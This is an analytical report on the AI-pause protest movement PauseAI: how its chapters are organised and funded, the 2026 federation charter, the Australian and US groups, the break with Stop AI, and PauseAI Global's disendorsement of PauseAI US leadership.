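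She argued more convincingly that apparently sudden mass protests draw on earlier organizing. Another participant in the debate said that the railway protests followed a long history of environmental campaigning in southern Germany. The participant added that the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident brought out huge crowds in Germany, which had a strong anti-nuclear movement, and almost nobody in countries without one. On this view, small protests keep an organization ready to respond to an event it cannot cause.

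The example of Pull the Plug partly supports both sides. In February 2026, when it was only a few months old, it brought as many marchers as PauseAI, which had been protesting for almost three years. But one of its founders, Frieda Lurken, had co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, so it started with some experience and contacts. PauseAI's supporters had also wanted this kind of alliance. In a comment on PauseAI's 2024 stipend appeal, Remmelt Ellen urged its organizers to look for common ground with communities worried about present harms.

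After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). "Suddenly the message clicks," Miller told Foot outside Downing Street. The critics were right that news coverage could attract supporters in a week on a scale that three years of protests had not. But because the chapter already existed, the newcomers had a name to search for and people who knew how to organize a demonstration. At most about one in twenty of them came to the November rally, even assuming that it was in London and that everyone there had joined in the surge. The chapter still has to turn the rest into volunteers, which is what PauseAI built its chapters to do.

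### The federation charter

PauseAI wrote formal rules for its chapters only after many of them existed. By then it needed to decide who could use its name and who was responsible for what a chapter told the public. Under PauseAI's published guide, the central organisation had no clear way to act on a complaint like the one a donor had made about the French chapter's messages.

Under the charter that PauseAI (2026) adopted on 26 March, a new local group needs approval from the head of its national chapter or from PauseAI's organizing director before it can use PauseAI's resources or appear on the website. A local group can remain informal, but a chapter must have a core team, show that it can run sustained campaigns and keep to PauseAI's standards. Each chapter accepts a common mission, values, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. It can add to these but not contradict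 them, and it decides almost everything else for itself.

PauseAI Global enforces the rules through a revocable licence to use the PauseAI name. Local groups refer regional press inquiries to their national chapter, and chapters pass important national ones to the communications director. PauseAI Global also wants control of the web domains and social media accounts that chapters depend on, but had not completed the transfer by mid-2026.

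The licence gives PauseAI Global the most power over chapters that have little of their own besides the name. The French chapter has its own members, staff and income, and could probably carry on under another name. The British chapter had to accept common rules just as PauseAI Global was running out of money to pay for it, so its terms were worse than those in the original guide. PauseAI US is outside the federation, so PauseAI Global cannot use the charter to discipline it, even though the public also knows it as PauseAI.

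## Chapters in the United States, Australia and other countries beyond Europe

Outside Europe, PauseAI often held a one-day protest in a country before it had a chapter there. On 13 May 2024, a week before a government summit on AI in Seoul, supporters protested in thirteen countries, including the United States, Brazil and Australia, according to *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, 2024). Only about 20 people came to the London protest, so some of the others may have been very small. PauseAI organized another international protest in February 2025, timed for the AI summit in Paris, and says that people in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of Congo took part.

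One determined person can hold a protest in an afternoon. A chapter has to keep meeting, recruit people and find a new leader when the first one leaves. PauseAI's international figures mix the two:

| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 13 countries | protests on one day |
| September 2025 | 13 countries | chapters |
| November 2025 | 15 | national chapters |
| February 2026 | 15 countries | participants in a campaign, by the Australian group's count |
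| Mid-2026 | 12 national groups | participants in PauseAI's first coordinated campaign |
| Mid-2026 | more than 15 countries | places with an "organised presence" |

The total of 15 chapters comes from PauseAI's November 2025 newsletter, *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. Volunteers in Canada, Serbia, Romania and India had recently formed groups, which should have raised the total from 13 in September to 17. PauseAI may already have counted two of the four in September, or two older chapters may have closed. The campaign figures for 2026 probably describe the same campaign, but they don't match either.

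The Indian group shows that an announcement is weak evidence of an established chapter. In mid-2026 PauseAI told donors that it had not yet built an organized presence in Asia and was still looking for contacts there. Either the Indian volunteers had stopped or PauseAI thought there were too few of them to count as an organized presence. The chapter that volunteers were preparing in the Philippines in November 2025 cannot have become established by then either.

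Little is known about PauseAI's groups in Canada and Africa. PauseAI announced the Canadian group without giving its size or its leaders' names. Volunteers were preparing a Nigerian chapter, but PauseAI does not seem to have reported whether it opened. Nor does it seem to have reported whether the Kenyan and Congolese protesters formed lasting groups. When PauseAI described the growth of its chapters to donors in mid-2026, it named seven countries, and Australia was the only one outside Europe.

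### PauseAI US

Holly Elmore trained as an evolutionary biologist and researched wild animal welfare before she began campaigning on AI. Her individual project became PauseAI US, which registered as a nonprofit in California on 24 January 2024, according to PauseAI. The Dutch foundation did not exist until 20 days later, so PauseAI US did not begin as its legal subsidiary. Elmore said the two bodies were separate largely because PauseAI US lobbied and had to follow American lobbying rules.

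In late 2024 PauseAI US had three full-time employees. Elmore ran it, Lee Green handled operations, and Felix De Simone lobbied in Washington and taught volunteers to write to their representatives. The organization worked with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which was mainly concerned about digital copies of performers. It was also seeking funding to put a proposal on California's 2026 ballot that would make AI developers strictly liable for harm.

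Salaries at PauseAI US came to $260,000 a year, and events and running costs brought its budget to almost $300,000. It had only enough money to last until the end of 2024. It asked for $150,000 to cover the first half of 2025 and raised $100,000. Most of that was a Bitcoin donation from Greg Colbourn, worth about $90,000 at the time, so PauseAI US depended on the same donor as PauseAI Global.

Elmore had also hoped for support from effective altruists, who were voting online on how to divide a donation fund. At one point PauseAI US led the vote among groups working on existential risk, but it won no money. She wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that she had spent a lot of time answering demanding questions and no longer thought it worth trying to convince effective altruists.

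PauseAI US trains volunteers to lead groups in their own cities, where they hold events, collect petition signatures and arrange meetings with their representatives. On an undated donation page, PauseAI US says it has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states, held 194 meetings with lawmakers and prompted over 5,000 calls and emails, but it does not say how many groups still meet. Elmore told Goldman that in April 2026 she was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. That summer, a member of her staff said the top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts.

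The calls are hard to count. In an earlier appeal for campaign software, PauseAI US said staff had to talk people through several steps to make a call, and callers then had to report it in a Google form. It knew of more than a thousand calls by then, and said 500 had helped to stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. PauseAI cited the same fight in September 2025, after the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Even if all 500 calls were about that vote, they averaged five per senator, and such a lopsided result probably didn't depend on them.

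### Paid staff or a volunteer network

During the 2024 fundraiser, the donor Michael Dickens asked whether he should give to PauseAI US or PauseAI Global. Elmore recommended PauseAI US, her own organization, while acknowledging her bias. She argued that most leading AI companies were American and that the US government had more power over them than any other government did. She added that lobbying happens mostly within one country, and that De Simone could do it full time, whereas PauseAI Global lobbied only occasionally.

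She also objected to how PauseAI Global worked. It had no full-time employees, and Joep Meindertsma ran most of it while also running a company. Volunteers held leadership positions, which she considered poor planning. He wanted to pay volunteers stipends, but she wanted to hire staff who would direct volunteers towards protests and grassroots lobbying. Both organizations said they wanted groups that met in person, but she thought PauseAI Global's focus on its online community attracted the wrong people for that. She expected her approach to grow better than a "patchwork of decentralized volunteer-led projects".

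De Simone's work complicates Elmore's case, because the volunteer network she criticized relied on him to lead several of PauseAI Global's teams at about the same time as he worked for PauseAI US. PauseAI Global also hired its first full-time employee, Ella Hughes, within weeks or months of her comments. Hughes came from union work and served as organizing director for about a year.

Elmore granted that PauseAI Global had a larger Discord server, a stronger social media presence and a much better website, and that people of any nationality could start helping online immediately. This mattered for people in countries without a chapter, where designers and programmers, for example, could still contribute. PauseAI says many national chapters began as conversations on its Discord server. Elmore thought PauseAI Global's best role was to help new national organizations get started.

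The Global model was also much cheaper. PauseAI Global made $600,000 last three years across more than 15 countries. At its late-2024 budget, PauseAI US would have spent that amount in about two years in one country. The comparison favours PauseAI Global partly because Meindertsma, Maxime Fournes and others worked unpaid, and a movement cannot count on finding such people everywhere. Comparing by number of countries also equates a handful of volunteers with a staffed lobbying operation.

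By the end of 2025, PauseAI Global had accepted much of Elmore's argument. It appointed paid executives and left protests and lobbying to the chapters, though it kept the open server and the stipends. PauseAI US relied on volunteers to lead its local groups.

The two organizations' different locations remained a problem for donors. In mid-2026 one potential donor liked PauseAI Global's strategy but had not given because it operated in neither the United States nor China, where companies were building the most advanced systems. The donor guessed, without evidence, that a treaty was three times as likely to succeed if it came from American rather than Australian policymakers. Australian volunteers answered that their country had good relations with Washington and traded heavily with China. One added that Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore could propose terms that neither power would see as surrender.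 That is a reasonable argument for organizing in Asia, which PauseAI had yet to do.

### Australia

The Australian group relies on volunteers and has no paid office. According to the log of its work on PauseAI's website, its first action was a Melbourne protest in February 2023 at an event where Sam Altman was speaking. The date must be wrong, because PauseAI did not exist until May. Altman spoke in Melbourne that June during a world tour, so the protest probably took place then.

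Volunteers protested in Melbourne again in February 2025 over what they saw as a missed opportunity at the Paris summit, and a newspaper group covered the protest. The Australian group then concentrated on politicians, mostly in Canberra. A founding director of its nonprofit is a maths teacher who had no political connections when he began contacting politicians in early 2025. Another founder, who works in IT, spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician. At the meeting that followed, the politician's assistant said that AI was not their department and that no constituent had ever raised it. The group now shares sample emails, compares the replies and can send an experienced volunteer along to a newcomer's first meeting.

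Many of the politicians the group met belonged to the legislature of the Australian Capital Territory, which covers Canberra and its surroundings. They were easy to reach but had little power over national AI policy. One of them, Mark Parton, used a budget hearing in July 2025 to ask about OpenAI's admission that its ChatGPT Agent might help novices develop biological weapons. Two others read aloud at an event the group held in October for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of human extinction from AI.

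The group petitioned the national parliament in September 2025 to require independent safety tests on advanced AI systems and to have Australia promote a treaty pausing their development. The petition gained 168 signatures in 30 days. The industry minister replied in December, pointing to voluntary measures and declining to commit to either request.

That month the government announced an AI safety institute, one of the group's three main policy goals. The log lists this as a success, but there is no evidence that the group influenced the decision. The group more plausibly persuaded five politicians to sign the Future of Life Institute's statement against building superintelligence. Volunteers had emailed the politicians or, in at least one case, asked in public, and Senator David Pocock agreed on the spot.

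Public recruitment was slower. At a festival stall in November 2025, 34 people stopped to talk for more than a minute, and two of them gave a photo for a petition. In January 2026 the group celebrated reaching 70 newsletter subscribers. In February, during the international campaign timed for an AI summit in India, it sent 70 emails to policymakers. It also recruited four of the 40 experts who signed an article in the French weekly Nouvel Obs.

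One director estimated that about half the people who joined cared much less about extinction than about other harms or grievances connected with AI. The volunteers try to bring conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction, even when someone asks about data centres. The group has hardly any costs, and the volunteers say it could carry on if PauseAI Global ran out of money. Its small size explains why its petition attracted so few people.

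### The break with Stop AI

PauseAI US had already enforced limits on what people did in its name. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were both involved in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, including breaking the law, which PauseAI rejected. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. Goldman gives only Elmore's account of the split.

Stop AI later protested against OpenAI. In September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices. The strike was legal but more extreme than anything PauseAI organized. PauseAI said it was not behind this strike or the one outside Google DeepMind, but expressed "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do uncomfortable things to warn the public. In December, police jailed Reichstadter for allegedly breaking a court order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

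In November 2025 Kirchner disappeared after allegedly assaulting one of Stop AI's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Callers then told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. He was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI said publicly that it had removed both founders in 2025 and remained committed to nonviolence.

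Elmore could therefore say that she had parted ways with Kirchner more than a year before the alleged threats. But the dispute doesn't show that she foresaw violence, because she had objected to illegal protest, and civil disobedience is usually peaceful. Despite the break, Goldman profiled the two groups together after the attack on Altman's home in April 2026, calling them "two anti-AI groups with similar names".

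### A shared name and the split of 2026

In its mid-2026 funding appeal, PauseAI Global described PauseAI US as a separate organization with different leaders and a different approach. One reader replied that the public would credit or blame each organization for what the other did, whatever their legal status, and that only a new name would change this.

The critic who refused to donate while the groups shared a name was angry about Elmore's posts on X, which the critic said included cruel personal attacks on people working in AI safety. The critic also said that both organizations had refused requests to oppose these attacks. Elmore had written that her posts represented the worldview of PauseAI US. A member of her staff defended her for telling people that joining an AI company was morally wrong. Another reader went through her posts and found much to like.

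A PauseAI Global employee first replied that the appeal was only an overview and that the organization would say more later. The critic thought this sounded like customer service. The employee then said that the shared history was not central to the appeal and that including it would have added to the confusion. The critic thanked the employee but had little hope of a full answer. The complaint about the missing history had some merit, because De Simone had worked for both groups and PauseAI Global had counted American volunteers' calls to senators as part of its own progress in 2025. Even after the leadership change that December, PauseAI described PauseAI US as one of the national organizations in a network it coordinated.

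Around September 2026, Fournes emailed supporters on behalf of PauseAI Global to say that "PauseAI officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". He wrote that the movement should criticize harmful actions but not attack people's character, because he considered such attacks incompatible with its commitment to nonviolence. He also wanted people in AI safety who were starting to support a pause to feel welcome.

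A supporter posted the email online under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, and commenters were divided over the decision. One said that Elmore's hostility had put them off joining the British chapter, because they had assumed PauseAI approved of her behavior. Yudkowsky said that in PauseAI Global's position he would be desperate to cut ties and would probably change the organization's name. But he did not endorse all its reasons, and several others thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as violence. They pointed out that the public needs to judge whether the people running AI companies can be trusted.

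Elmore had also called for AI company employees to be tried on the model of the Allies' trials of Nazi leaders at Nuremberg. One commenter regarded this as a call for state violence. Another replied that societies use courts instead of violence. The host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, where Elmore had been a guest, thought she sometimes judged people without explaining her reasons well enough. He still valued her because she made it easier for others to say that building dangerous AI is wrong. Other commenters doubted that harsh personal criticism changes public opinion, and nobody offered direct evidence about its effect on support for a pause.

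Even if its principle was too broad, PauseAI Global had a practical reason to act, because it was short of money and some donors disliked PauseAI US. But it could not take the name away from an organization outside its federation by making a public statement. One commenter suggested that a funder might persuade Elmore to hand over the name and start a more combative group under another one. Another thought PauseAI Global should consider changing its own name, but worried that this would reward behaviour PauseAI Global objected to. Fournes told American supporters that he looked forward to working with them. The supporter who posted his email found the situation "really confusing" for volunteers and newcomers, since PauseAI US still ran the local groups American recruits were likely to find.
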